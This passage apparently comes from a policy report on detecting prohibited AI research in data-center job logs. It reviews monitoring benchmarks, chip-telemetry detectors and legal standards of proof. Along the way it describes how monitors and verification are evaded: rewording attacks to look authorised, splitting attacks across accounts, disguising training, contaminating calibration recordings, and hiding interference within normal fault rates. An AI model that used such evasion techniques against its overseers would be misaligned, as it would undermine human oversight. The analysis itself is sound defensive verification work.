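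Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, show that this is a limit on every method, not a weakness of one test. They add two more boundaries to the first. For the running example, the three boundaries give these ranges, which again describe very large logs:

| Shift per project job, in standard deviations | What the scores can reveal |
|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Nothing |
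| 1.35 to 4.0 | That some jobs are suspicious, but not which |
| 4.0 to 8.7 | Most of the project's jobs, with some mistakes |
| Above 8.7 | Every one of the project's jobs |

Between 1.35 and 4.0, any list of suspects would contain about as many errors as the project has jobs, so it would be no more accurate than an empty list. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) concludes that it is more reasonable in such cases to test whether any signals exist than to try to identify them all. Such a test is often enough for a scientist, who may only want to know whether any genes affect a disease. But an inspector who can't name the jobs has only a general claim, like those in the secrecy cases, and the operator has nothing specific to rebut.

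Even after finding the right workgroup, the inspector could not reliably tell from the scores which jobs belonged to the project. Suppose the inspector knew that a fifth of the workgroup's 2,000 jobs belonged to it, each with the half-point shift. Only about four jobs would score high enough to be more likely than not part of the project, and about two of those would be innocent. The inspector would need other evidence to identify the project's jobs, such as the files that passed between them.

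An inspector could still use the scores to decide where to look for that evidence. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that detecting a cluster takes a weaker signal than locating it. They suggest running a less demanding system that only detects clusters, and switching to a more demanding one when it finds something. Similarly, an inspector could score brief records of every job, and read the code and data only where the scores are unusual.

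### What a known grouping is worth

Detection depends as much on which groups of jobs could be the project as on the strength of the signal. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) compares several kinds of hidden pattern. If the log divides into known groups that don't overlap, and the project's *K* jobs fill one of them, the shift needed per job is roughly 1/√*K*. If the project could be any *K* of the *n* jobs in the log, the shift needed is roughly √*n*/*K* or 1, whichever is smaller. For a project of 400 jobs in a log of 1,000,000, the shifts needed are about 0.05 in the first case and 1 in the second.

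These results ignore factors that grow slowly with the size of the log. With the same error rates as in the earlier table, a project that filled one of 2,500 known groups would need a shift of about 0.27 per job to be detected. That is still about a ninth of the 2.5 it would need if its jobs were scattered.

A project is harder to detect if it shows up only in the connections between jobs. Suppose every pair of its 400 jobs looks slightly more related than two unrelated jobs would, but nobody knows which 400 to examine. Testing every possible set is impractical, because a million jobs contain more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sets of 400. Choi and colleagues find that such a search could detect a shift of roughly 0.05 per pair, while the best fast methods need roughly 1. Their argument that no fast method could do much better depends on an unproved conjecture, and mathematicians have found related problems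 where the same reasoning fails without extra assumptions.

Records of which job read which file would avoid most of this difficulty, so requiring these records could help reveal small projects more than a better suspicion score would.

### Work outside the log

These calculations all assume that the project's jobs are in the log. A random audit can draw only from existing records, so 3,000 clean checks provide no evidence about unlogged work. Partial gaps can also reduce the chance of detection disproportionately. If only half of the project's 400 jobs appear in its workgroup's 2,000 records, the total moves by 2.2 standard deviations instead of 4.5, and the chance of passing the corrected threshold falls from 64% to 3%. Power readings can show that work is missing only if that work used more power than the error in the readings.

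Other work takes place in clusters that nobody monitors. The draft treaty requires registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the institute behind the draft, warns that many smaller clusters could together train a large model. It adds a memory limit to the registration rule, which MIRI expects to make such an operation more expensive and easier to discover.

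That change addresses large training runs, but eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study, and that is only half the registration limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Monitoring inference content would also have to cover nearly all the relevant clusters to give high confidence, because running a finished model takes relatively few chips. Shavit acknowledges a similar limit for chip inspections, where the amount of unmonitored computing determines the smallest training run that inspectors can detect.

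The inspector may get another chance if the team later uses its results on a large monitored cluster. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs there for relevant methods that were previously unknown. A single record of a run that used a forbidden method could expose the breach, and random audits work well when one record is enough.

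## How well automated detectors have done in tests

Most of the detection and false-positive rates so far have been invented. Researchers have started to measure real ones in experiments where a language model looks for one harmful aim spread over many sessions with an AI agent. Like a job record, a session may look harmless until somebody reads it alongside the others. The aims in these tests are mostly cyberattacks and weapons, and nobody seems to have published a test of detecting a prohibited AI research project from job records.

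### One session, the whole log or 50 entries

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces CSTM-Bench, a set of 54 artificial scenarios. Each gives an AI agent a role and a list of things it must not do, such as a customer-support agent that must not reveal internal systems. In 26 scenarios, somebody pursues an attack over an average of about 24 sessions, and only about four messages belong to the attack. Another 14 contain only ordinary work. The remaining 14 are also harmless, but Azarafrooz designed them to look suspicious. In some, a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval, which the agent's rules allow.

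Azarafrooz gave the scenarios to three readers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The one-session reader judged each session separately and flagged the scenario if any session seemed to break the rules. The whole-log reader received every message in order. The selected-set reader received up to 50 entries chosen by a program that ranked messages by how surprising they were and merged similar ones. Azarafrooz then had another model reword the attack sessions so that they appeared authorised, left the harmless scenarios unchanged, and ran the readers again.

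| Reader | Attacks found | Attacks found after rewording | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, suspicious-looking work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected set of 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The original attacks were a poor test of mosaic reasoning, because each had at least one session that revealed it. With these attacks, the extra context mainly reduced false alarms. The one-session reader wrongly flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios, the whole-log reader flagged 7, and the selected-set reader flagged 3.

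The reworded attacks are closer to the inspector's problem. In 12 of them, the one-session reader found nothing wrong with any session, so the attack was visible only when sessions were combined. The whole-log reader found five of those 12. The selected-set reader found six, but the benchmark had already collected the right sessions for it, whereas an inspector would have to link the jobs first.

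*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) also suggests that linking the right job records is not enough to detect a prohibited project. Steinberg and Gal split the work of creating a software vulnerability into routine programming tasks, then showed AI code reviewers the combined result. The reviewers still approved 24.8% of the changes that contained a confirmed vulnerability.

Reading the whole log can also make detection worse. After the rewording, the whole-log reader missed six attacks that the one-session reader still found. Azarafrooz attributes this to the harmless sessions drowning out the suspicious ones. The logs weren't too long for the model, since even the longest took up less than 15% of the text it could read at once.

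The selected-set reader found five of those six attacks, but it's unclear why. The longest attack scenario has 40 messages, so a set of 50 entries could have held every message unless the program split some up. The improvement may have come from merging and reordering the messages, or from giving the model different instructions, rather than from leaving anything out.

These samples are very small. Three false alarms in 14 scenarios are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 51%, and zero in 14 is compatible with a rate as high as 19%. On the reworded attacks, the selected-set reader found seven that the whole-log reader missed, and the whole-log reader found one that the selected-set reader missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz therefore advises treating every number as a sign of the direction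 of a difference, not its exact size. All the models came from one company, and nobody had tried to improve their instructions.

### A running list of capabilities

*Magnet* tests a method that resembles the inspector's template. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires, such as a web form that captures passwords. After each session, a language model marks which of these the AI's answers have provided. The detector adds them to a running list for that user and never removes any, so repeating a session doesn't change the list. It flags the user once the list covers a chosen fraction of what any one attack requires. The detector ignores what users say they want, because a false explanation is easy to invent, and this makes it a version of the fit test of purpose.

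The experiment compared this running list with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other selected the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the listed attacks and judged them together. The results come as precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is another name for the detection rate, and F1 combines the two:

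F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Magnet* calls its test set balanced but doesn't give the number of attacks. A split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases reproduces all the published figures. With that split, the running list, for example, would have found 126 attacks and raised six false alarms, for a precision of 95.5%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of exactly 84%. Its false-positive rate would be 6 in 168, or about 3.6%.

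| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| 20 selected messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 4.2% |
| Running list | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 3.6% |

Pooling evidence clearly helped here, because both detectors that pooled it found far more attacks than the one that evaluated each session separately. The detector that kept a running list beat the one that used 20 selected messages by only five attacks and one false alarm, which could easily be chance.

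The running list should be harder to overwhelm with repeated messages. When the experimenters copied one session 25 times, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the selected messages and from 73% to 66% for the running list. But with 5 to 15 copies, the selected messages did about as well or better.

Adding harmless sessions barely changed any of the three detectors' F1 scores, but the test doesn't settle whether harmless activity can hide an attack. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious questions. With the stronger of two models, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one rose from 71% to 86%. But when harmful users mixed in enough harmless questions, false positives rose sharply for every classifier tested. Those harmless questions came from the same technical fields as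 the harmful ones, which may explain why they had a larger effect than the harmless sessions in the other test. The harmless jobs in a data center would also closely resemble the suspicious ones.

*Magnet*'s harmless cases were real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. The conversations are probably easier to clear than the records of an innocent team doing nearly the same work as a guilty one. Counting failed attempts as harmless is also a problem, since an inspector might want to flag a team that tried to do forbidden research and failed.

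A list that only grows would also keep every mistake. As calculated earlier, even one labelling error in 1,000 jobs would affect 86% of innocent workgroups. The inspector could clear the list every few months, but might then miss a slow project.

The experiment covered only phishing and making an incendiary device, and experts had listed the components of such attacks in advance. *Magnet* acknowledges that the method can't find an attack whose components nobody has listed. The inspector's templates have the same weakness.

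### What the scores mean when violations are rare

A precision of 95.5% sounds as though an inspector could nearly always trust a flag. But half of *Magnet*'s test cases seem to have been attacks, and precision depends on that share. With the same detection and false-positive rates, far fewer flags would be correct in a realistic log:

| Detector | Correct flags if half are guilty | Correct flags at 1 in 500 | Correct flags at 1 in 10,000 |
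|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 20 selected messages | 94.5% | 3.3% | 0.17% |
| Running list | 95.5% | 4.0% | 0.21% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 in 500 of the running list's flags would be correct, and its F1 would fall from 84% to 0.4%. In the running example, it would flag about 18 innocent workgroups and have a 75% chance of flagging the guilty one.

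The detector that judges sessions separately has the most reliable flags at every base rate, but it misses more than half of the attacks. An F1 score doesn't show this trade-off. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 because misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark, and instead reports the detection rate at a false-positive rate below 10%. This is a better measure for an inspector, although a 10% rate would flag 50 innocent workgroups in the running example.

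Tests would have to be much larger to show that a detector is good enough. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector with 75% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 13,000 for half of its flags to be correct. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, researchers would have to run the detector on about 40,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 500, they would need about 2,000. If a detector raised no false alarms on *Magnet*'s 168 harmless cases, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.8% at the same confidence level.

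A detector's performance is hard to measure in use because an inspector would rarely know for certain which flags were right. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained a detector on simulated traffic from an AI company, with 98% of sessions harmless. On a scale where 1 means perfect precision and recall, the detector scored 0.993 when Lee compared its flags with the truth, but only 0.313 against the incomplete and mistaken labels that a real safety team would have. Because the data were simulated, the high score is little evidence of how the detector would perform on real traffic. But the gap between the scores shows that an inspector who checks a detector only against past findings could badly misjudge it.

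### Pooling evidence across accounts

*Magnet* assumes that each attacker uses one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that doesn't make this assumption. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups requests with similar content, even if they come from different accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.

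The researchers hid computer-security attacks, each split across several accounts, among harmless conversations with AI agents. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a monitor that pooled conversations caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. With 100 for each harmful one, it caught 66% and wrongly refused 1.5%, while an ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same refusal rate. The restricted project in the running example would be much harder to find, because there are about 2,500 other jobs for each of its own.

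These figures also use different units. An attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any of the attack's requests, whereas the false-positive rate is per conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, an innocent team with 100 conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one refusal if the errors were independent.

This monitor went through more adversarial testing than most. Six people attacked successive versions for two months and could see its scores and groupings. They found that it sometimes split the evidence of one attack across several groups, and that it kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to address both problems, but they still expect that a determined attacker could hide some evidence.

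*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a company could use only the content of users' questions to spot groups of accounts that were copying its AI model. Khilar planted groups of 50 such accounts in real chat traffic. The monitor looked for accounts whose topics were unusual in the same way, and compared each week's most distinctive group with those of earlier weeks. Innocent users also form groups, for example when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problem, so a copying campaign is visible only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive innocent group.

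Khilar's monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%, when tested on 17 weeks of data that had not been used to design it. But the planted accounts were at least 14% of the accounts under examination. None of the detectors both found campaigns reliably and kept false alarms to the intended 1% when the planted accounts were 2.5% or less, and a single guilty workgroup among 500 would be only 0.2%.

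Khilar also simulated innocent groups of 3 or 10 accounts that were testing the model on a standard set of maths problems. These groups set off false alarms in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as the monitor flagged real copying. Many permitted teams run evaluations too, so an inspector could mistake their work for a prohibited project.

Khilar also found that thresholds meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks gave them in 12% of later weeks, because users' behaviour had changed. In another test, one version of the monitor raised no false alarms in 960 samples of harmless traffic. The true rate could still be as high as 12%, because the samples came from only 24 weeks and those from the same week were not independent, leaving 24 independent observations. If all 960 samples had been independent, the result would have implied a rate below 0.3%.

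One of Khilar's more encouraging results came from combining the content of questions with other evidence. If payment records or similar data had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor could find 96% to 100% of all its accounts. The test made this easier than it would be in practice, because Khilar set the threshold with hindsight and gave the monitor the size of the campaign. Still, it suggests that an inspector might do better by starting with a few reliable links between jobs and looking for similar work than by searching the whole log for anything odd.

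### Tests on AI chips

Two studies have tested detectors on AI training itself, although they used readings from chips instead of job records. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar signals during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Over five rounds, they also invented ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. Against the hardest types of disguise it had not seen before, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

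Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that one chip drew during its declared work and flagged any current that looked different. This method detected all 188 hidden episodes of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from.

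The method also depends on a recording that contains only declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault. Khilar's monitor had a similar weakness, because a campaign that was already growing during the calibration weeks was much harder to detect.

Neither study tried to identify what the training was for. In the running example, 70% of innocent workgroups do small training runs, so a perfect detector of training would flag about 350 innocent workgroups along with the guilty one.

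## How strong the case must be before acting on it

If restricted projects are rare, most of the workgroups that today's detectors flag will be innocent. The inspector still has to decide what to do about each one, because ignoring a flag could mean missing a real project. How much evidence the inspector needs depends on the action they are considering.

### Deriving a threshold from the cost of errors

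Suppose the inspector puts the probability of a restricted project at *p*. A finding against the workgroup has a probability of 1 − *p* of being wrong, and clearing it has a probability of *p* of being wrong. If a wrong accusation costs C_wrong and a missed project costs C_missed, a finding has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_wrong is less than *p* × C_missed, which is the same as

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

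If a wrong accusation is nine times as bad as a missed project, the probability that the project exists should be at least 90% before anyone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives a threshold for criminal trials this way. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is how the standard in civil cases is usually read. American courts also have an intermediate standard, perhaps 75% to 80%, for weighty civil decisions such as committing somebody to a hospital. Judges disagree about what probability the criminal standard requires. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) cites a survey in which almost a third of judges equated it with certainty and more than two-thirds with 95% or less.

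In the running example, 400 slightly suspicious jobs gave a 22% probability of a prohibited project, so a finding on that evidence would have a 78% chance of being wrong. If a false finding is nine times as harmful as a missed project, the expected harm of making the finding would be about 32 times that of clearing the workgroup. Even the higher base rate gave a probability of only 85%, which is below the 90% needed to justify a finding.

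The inspector also has to show both that the jobs belong together and that they serve a forbidden aim. If each claim is 90% probable and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is only 81%. Courts arguably let a case succeed when each part meets the standard separately, but an inspector who did the same would accuse too many innocent teams.

The formula doesn't specify who should choose the costs. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

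Somebody who thinks a restricted project could lead to a catastrophe might say that missing one is 1,000 times as bad as making a wrong accusation. The inspector would then need only about a 0.1% probability of a violation to make a finding. But the assumed base rate is 0.2%, so the inspector could declare all 500 workgroups in violation without reading any records. That would defeat the purpose of the agreement, because no team would gain anything by complying. The harm from missing a project is a better reason to investigate more workgroups than to accuse more of them.

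### Five steps from a flag to a finding

Most steps an inspector can take harm an innocent team far less than a finding would, so they need less evidence. The table applies the formula to five steps, using invented harm values on a scale where missing a project counts as 100.

| Step | Cost if the team is innocent | Probability needed | What the step can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | 0.1 | 0.1% | A closer reading of the existing records by software |
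| Request for an explanation | 1 | 1% | The team's own account, with any dated research plan |
| Fuller records | 10 | 9% | Code, training data and research notes |
| Inspection | 50 | 33% | Interviews, and tests of the models and methods themselves |
| Finding | 900 | 90% | No new evidence |

These thresholds assume that each step would stop a real project, which overstates how effective the early steps are. If only one guilty team in ten reveals itself when the inspector asks for an explanation, asking a guilty team saves 10 units on average instead of 100, and the threshold for asking rises from 1% to 9%, before counting the harm from warning a guilty team.

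At a probability of 22%, the inspector can ask for an explanation and for fuller records, but can't yet inspect. It makes sense to ask for the explanation first, because a good one could make the other steps unnecessary. Suppose 80% of innocent teams could produce a dated research plan that accounts for the jobs, but only 20% of guilty teams could. If this team produces one, the probability falls to about 6%, and the inspector can stop there. If it can't, the probability rises to 52%.

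The inspector might then ask for the code and data, and find that the team tested its method on general text that its declared product doesn't need. If this is three times as likely with a restricted project as without one, the probability rises to 77%. An inspection might also find a working version of the forbidden method, which, with a likelihood ratio of 25, would raise the probability to about 99%. As before, each ratio has to allow for the evidence already counted.

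One log can therefore justify a question without coming close to justifying a finding. The 22% also depends on the jobs being independent, and a slight correlation between them would make it too low to justify even a flag. If an assumption proves wrong, an inspector can withdraw a question much more easily than a finding, so a finding should hold under any reasonable choice of assumptions.

A log also leaves out evidence that the inspector could easily get. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should expect all the evidence a conscientious investigation would produce, however probable the case looks without it. The case of Sally Clark, whom an English court wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons, shows why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence at her trial raised the probability of guilt from about 8% to 70% in a later model of the case.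 Evidence that one of the boys had been ill, which emerged only during her appeal, cut it to less than 0.5%.

The first two steps could be automatic. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties and propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections under an AI treaty, without a government having to accuse anyone. They say that states have not demanded special inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would help, but because false alarms are frequent, it would be safer for them to trigger a question than an inspection. If the inspector also questioned some workgroups at random, being questioned would carry less stigma and give a guilty team less warning.

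### Whether a pattern can ever be enough

If the log pattern alone reached a probability of 95%, the formula would allow a finding, but many philosophers and lawyers think that some kinds of evidence can't support a verdict however high the probability. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. There were no tickets, so nobody could tell who had paid. Each spectator was more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, so the organisers could apparently sue any of them and win, even those who had paid. In a similar puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody knows which prisoner took no part.

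American courts faced a real case of this kind after a bus forced a Massachusetts driver named Betty Smith into a parked car in 1941. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company ran a bus line on that street, so the bus was probably that company's. The courts refused to hold the company liable based on these "mathematical chances".

An inspector might have 20 workgroups with identical scores and know that 19 of them are running restricted projects. Each workgroup would then have a 95% probability of guilt. If the inspector issued findings against all 20, one finding would be wrong, and the scores would not show which.

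One reply is that all evidence is statistical. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases about a bus that caused an accident. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, and the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts usually accept the witness and reject the market share, even though the chance of error is the same. Some scholars call this a bias and say trials would be more accurate without it, but most have looked for a reason to keep the distinction. Ross lists six such reasons, three of which are useful for judging a case built on logs.

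Thomson thinks some statistical evidence is inadequate because it has no causal connection to the alleged act. The cab in an accident may have looked red to a witness because it was red, but the share of red cabs in the city has no such connection to the accident. Other statistics can have one. If the racial makeup of a company's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

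Job records do better on this test than the rodeo figures, because the team's work produced them. But Thomson also points out that a driver who saw a cab without seeing its colour has evidence that it was a cab but none that it was red, because a cab's colour doesn't affect whether it looks like a cab. Similarly, much of a log, such as filtering and evaluation jobs, is evidence that a team is developing a model but not that its method is forbidden, because those jobs would look the same either way. The inspector needs evidence that the forbidden part of the work would have produced, such as tests of how well the method works on many unrelated tasks.

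Enoch and colleagues think the important question is whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that the court would probably not have believed the accusation if it had been false. Somebody who reads in a newspaper that their lottery ticket lost has a sensitive belief, because the paper would probably have printed different numbers if the ticket had won. Somebody who believes it only because of the long odds may be just as likely to be right, but their belief isn't sensitive, because they would have believed the same thing if the ticket had won.

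Enoch and colleagues defend the distinction because of the incentives it creates, a point they repeat in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* They don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. If the rodeo's organisers could win against anyone in the stands, buying a ticket would protect nobody from losing. Similarly, a team has little reason to avoid forbidden research if its log would lead to a finding against it whether or not it did any.

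This test is harder to pass than it looks. This team tuned training code and generated synthetic text in the same week, but it would probably have done so even without a forbidden aim. It would probably still have been developing models, and most permitted model developers did both. The combination seems sensitive because few innocent workgroups overall did both in the earlier example.

A court can convict an innocent person on good but mistaken testimony without doing anything wrong. Yet both tests imply that the court should have rejected the testimony, because it was neither caused by the defendant's guilt nor sensitive to the truth. Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, considers this implausible. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, adds that a court can't tell whether evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether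 the defendant is guilty.

Smith proposes that the evidence as a whole must give "normic support", which means that if the accusation were false despite the evidence, this would need more explanation than if it were true. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one of them has paid. If a man with a television turns out to be the one who paid, this needs no special explanation, because one of the 100 did pay. But if a witness says she saw him steal it and he is innocent, there must be a reason why she lied or was mistaken. Smith treats normic support as a necessary condition, which a court could apply alongside a probability threshold.

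Under this rule, a workgroup that matches a template no better than a few innocent workgroups do can easily be explained as one of those innocent few. A research note describing the jobs as steps towards a general training method would be much harder to explain away.

The most relevant dispute is over DNA evidence. Police with no suspect may search a database for a profile that matches a crime-scene sample, much as an inspector might search every workgroup for a match to a template. Smith accepts that such a match alone probably can't meet his standard, because an innocent person could match by chance. Di Bello replies in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if DNA evidence fails this standard, virtually no other evidence used in trials would pass. Some American appeals courts have accepted a database match as sufficient for a conviction, and one cited odds of one in a quintillion that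 somebody else was the source.

Those decisions suggest that a pattern could support a finding if innocent matches were rare enough and the inspector could measure how rare they were. Log analysis is very far from meeting those conditions. The strictest test considered so far had a false-positive rate of 1 in 50,000, and that figure depended on assumptions about innocent teams.

In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Silva defends a standard that combines normic support with a probability threshold. He argues that statistics can provide normic support when they reveal a person's own disposition to pursue a goal. A team that had repeatedly returned to the same forbidden research after orders to stop might be an example. Other teams' records would be a worse basis for acting against a team. In one of Silva's examples, a man from a family of habitual gatecrashers attends a bullfight, and Silva assumes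 that the man should not lose in court because of what his relatives do.

Inspectors don't have to settle this debate, because they usually have more evidence available than there was at the rodeo. A reasonable rule would require at least one piece of evidence that ties the jobs to the forbidden aim, such as a document that sets out the plan or a witness who worked on it, though documents can be fake and witnesses can have grudges. The best evidence would be the resulting method or model, since the agreement defines restricted research largely by its effects. Inspectors could train a small model with the method and measure how much computing it saves. Such evidence would probably satisfy all three tests, and the pattern in the log would help inspectors find it.

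### What the operator needs in order to answer

An operator can't answer an accusation that consists only of a high score. It needs to know which jobs the inspector has grouped together, what links them, and which part of a restricted project each one is supposed to be. It could then show, for example, that two teams shared an account or that a supposed link was only a popular file that many unrelated jobs use.

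The operator also needs to know which innocent teams the inspector used for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Charles Shonubi, who was arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his body. He had made seven earlier trips, and a prosecution expert used data on 117 other smugglers to calculate that he was 99% likely to have carried at least 2,090 grams on those trips. But Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on a bridge, and comparing him with other toll collectors would have given a very different estimate. An operator could similarly object that the inspector had compared a team of model developers with every workgroup in the data center. Correcting the comparison group can make the same records count against a restricted project instead of for one.

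The inspector can withhold some details, such as the templates the workgroup didn't match and the exact score that triggers a flag. These would help a future violator and are of little use to an innocent team.

Once the inspector has made a specific case, it is fair to expect the operator to answer it, since the operator has most of the evidence about what its jobs are for. An American court took this approach in a 1980 case about damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo. Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. According to Smith, the court treated the colour and logo as an initial case that Hertz owned the truck, and Hertz could rebut it with evidence that it didn't own or control the truck.

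How much silence should count against an operator depends on how often innocent operators would stay silent too. Suppose 90% of guilty operators would refuse to explain a set of jobs. If 50% of innocent ones would also refuse, because the explanation would reveal a new product, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If the inspector offers a way to answer that protects trade secrets, and only 10% of innocent operators still refuse, the ratio rises to 9. Silence should therefore count for little until the operator has received the details, has had enough time to reply, and can do so safely. Missing records should also count for less if the operator wasn't required to keep them.

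One way to protect the secrets is to keep the full records in the data center and give the inspector only a digital fingerprint of each. When the inspector has a question, the operator loads the relevant records into an isolated computer on site. The computer checks them against the fingerprints and releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether every training run used data from the declared plan. Each side could run the check on its own equipment and compare the results. This works best for questions with definite answers. Deciding whether a method is really meant for customer service takes more judgement, so an AI reviewer inside the isolated computer could make mistakes that neither side would easily notice.

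Daley uses "filterability" for the general requirement that the inspected side be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on, as well as being told that its secrets are safe. He considers it unproven that monitoring of large AI clusters could achieve this against a hostile state. He also describes a possible feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict its records, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other side demands more access and the fear grows.

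### Telling malfunction from malice

Some flags come from faults in the monitoring system, so the inspector also has to decide whether a person caused the flag. A record may fail to match its fingerprint because somebody altered it, a stray particle flipped a bit in the computer's memory, or the checking software has a bug. The agreement won't last long if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but cheating becomes much safer if they always accept malfunction as an excuse.

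To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it must exceed what the cheater would gain. If 80% of cheaters are detected and penalized, the penalty has to be more than 1.25 times the gain. But if a guilty team can pass off nine out of ten flags as malfunctions, its chance of being penalized falls to 8%, and the penalty has to be more than 12.5 times the gain. Random checks need to catch a cheater only once, but a single catch is much less useful if the cheater can explain it away.

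Both sides could test the monitoring system before the agreement starts, to learn which faults are normal and how often they occur. They could then agree on a monthly limit on unexplained faults at each site. If a site exceeded the limit, the operator would have to disclose more and more until the investigation established whether the cause was an error or deliberate cheating.

A cheater could exploit this arrangement by staying within the normal range. If a site has about 10 natural faults a month and the limit is 20, the cheater can cause about 10 more without triggering an investigation. Frequent false alarms would make this easier, because inspectors who have seen hundreds of harmless anomalies will tend to dismiss the next one. Planning further investigative steps doesn't solve this if inspectors have learned to ignore the first sign.

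The inspector could counter interference disguised as ordinary faults by fully investigating a random fifth of all anomalies. If a cheater caused ten anomalies a month, that month's sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one. Investigators would still have to recognise the interference as deliberate, and moving the affected jobs to other machines can help. A hardware fault should stay with the old machines, whereas mismatches that follow one team's jobs point to its software or its conduct. The test may still not show whether the team was careless or dishonest. If investigators can't tell which, they should end the investigation without a finding.

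### When waiting is the greater risk

All these steps take time, and a fast-moving project might finish first. Daley warns that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model, the discovery "provides information, not a warning". The danger is greater for small research projects, because a typical set of experiments may need only a week on one server.

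Suppose the steps from a question to an inspection take two months, and a real project has a 20% chance of finishing in any month. A real project would then have a 36% chance of finishing before the inspection was over. If the project has a 22% chance of being real, the chance that the inspector's caution would let a restricted project succeed is about 8%, which would be far too high if the result were a catastrophe.

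This is a good argument for acting early, but the inspector could do so without making a finding, by ordering the operator to preserve its records and pause the suspicious jobs while the investigation continues. On the earlier scale, a two-month pause would save 36 units on average if the project is real. A probability of 22% is enough to justify the pause if it would do 5 units of harm to an innocent team, because the threshold is then 12%, but not if it would do 20 units, which raises the threshold to 36%. The inspector should therefore pause only the jobs in question, and the pause should end automatically unless new evidence justifies extending it.

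A pause can't make people forget what they have learned, and a guilty team might carry on in a cluster that nobody monitors. Daley suggests rapid challenges and consequences that increase in stages, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's markets. Suspicion is enough to justify closer inspection, but losing market access is a penalty and should wait for a finding that the rules were broken.

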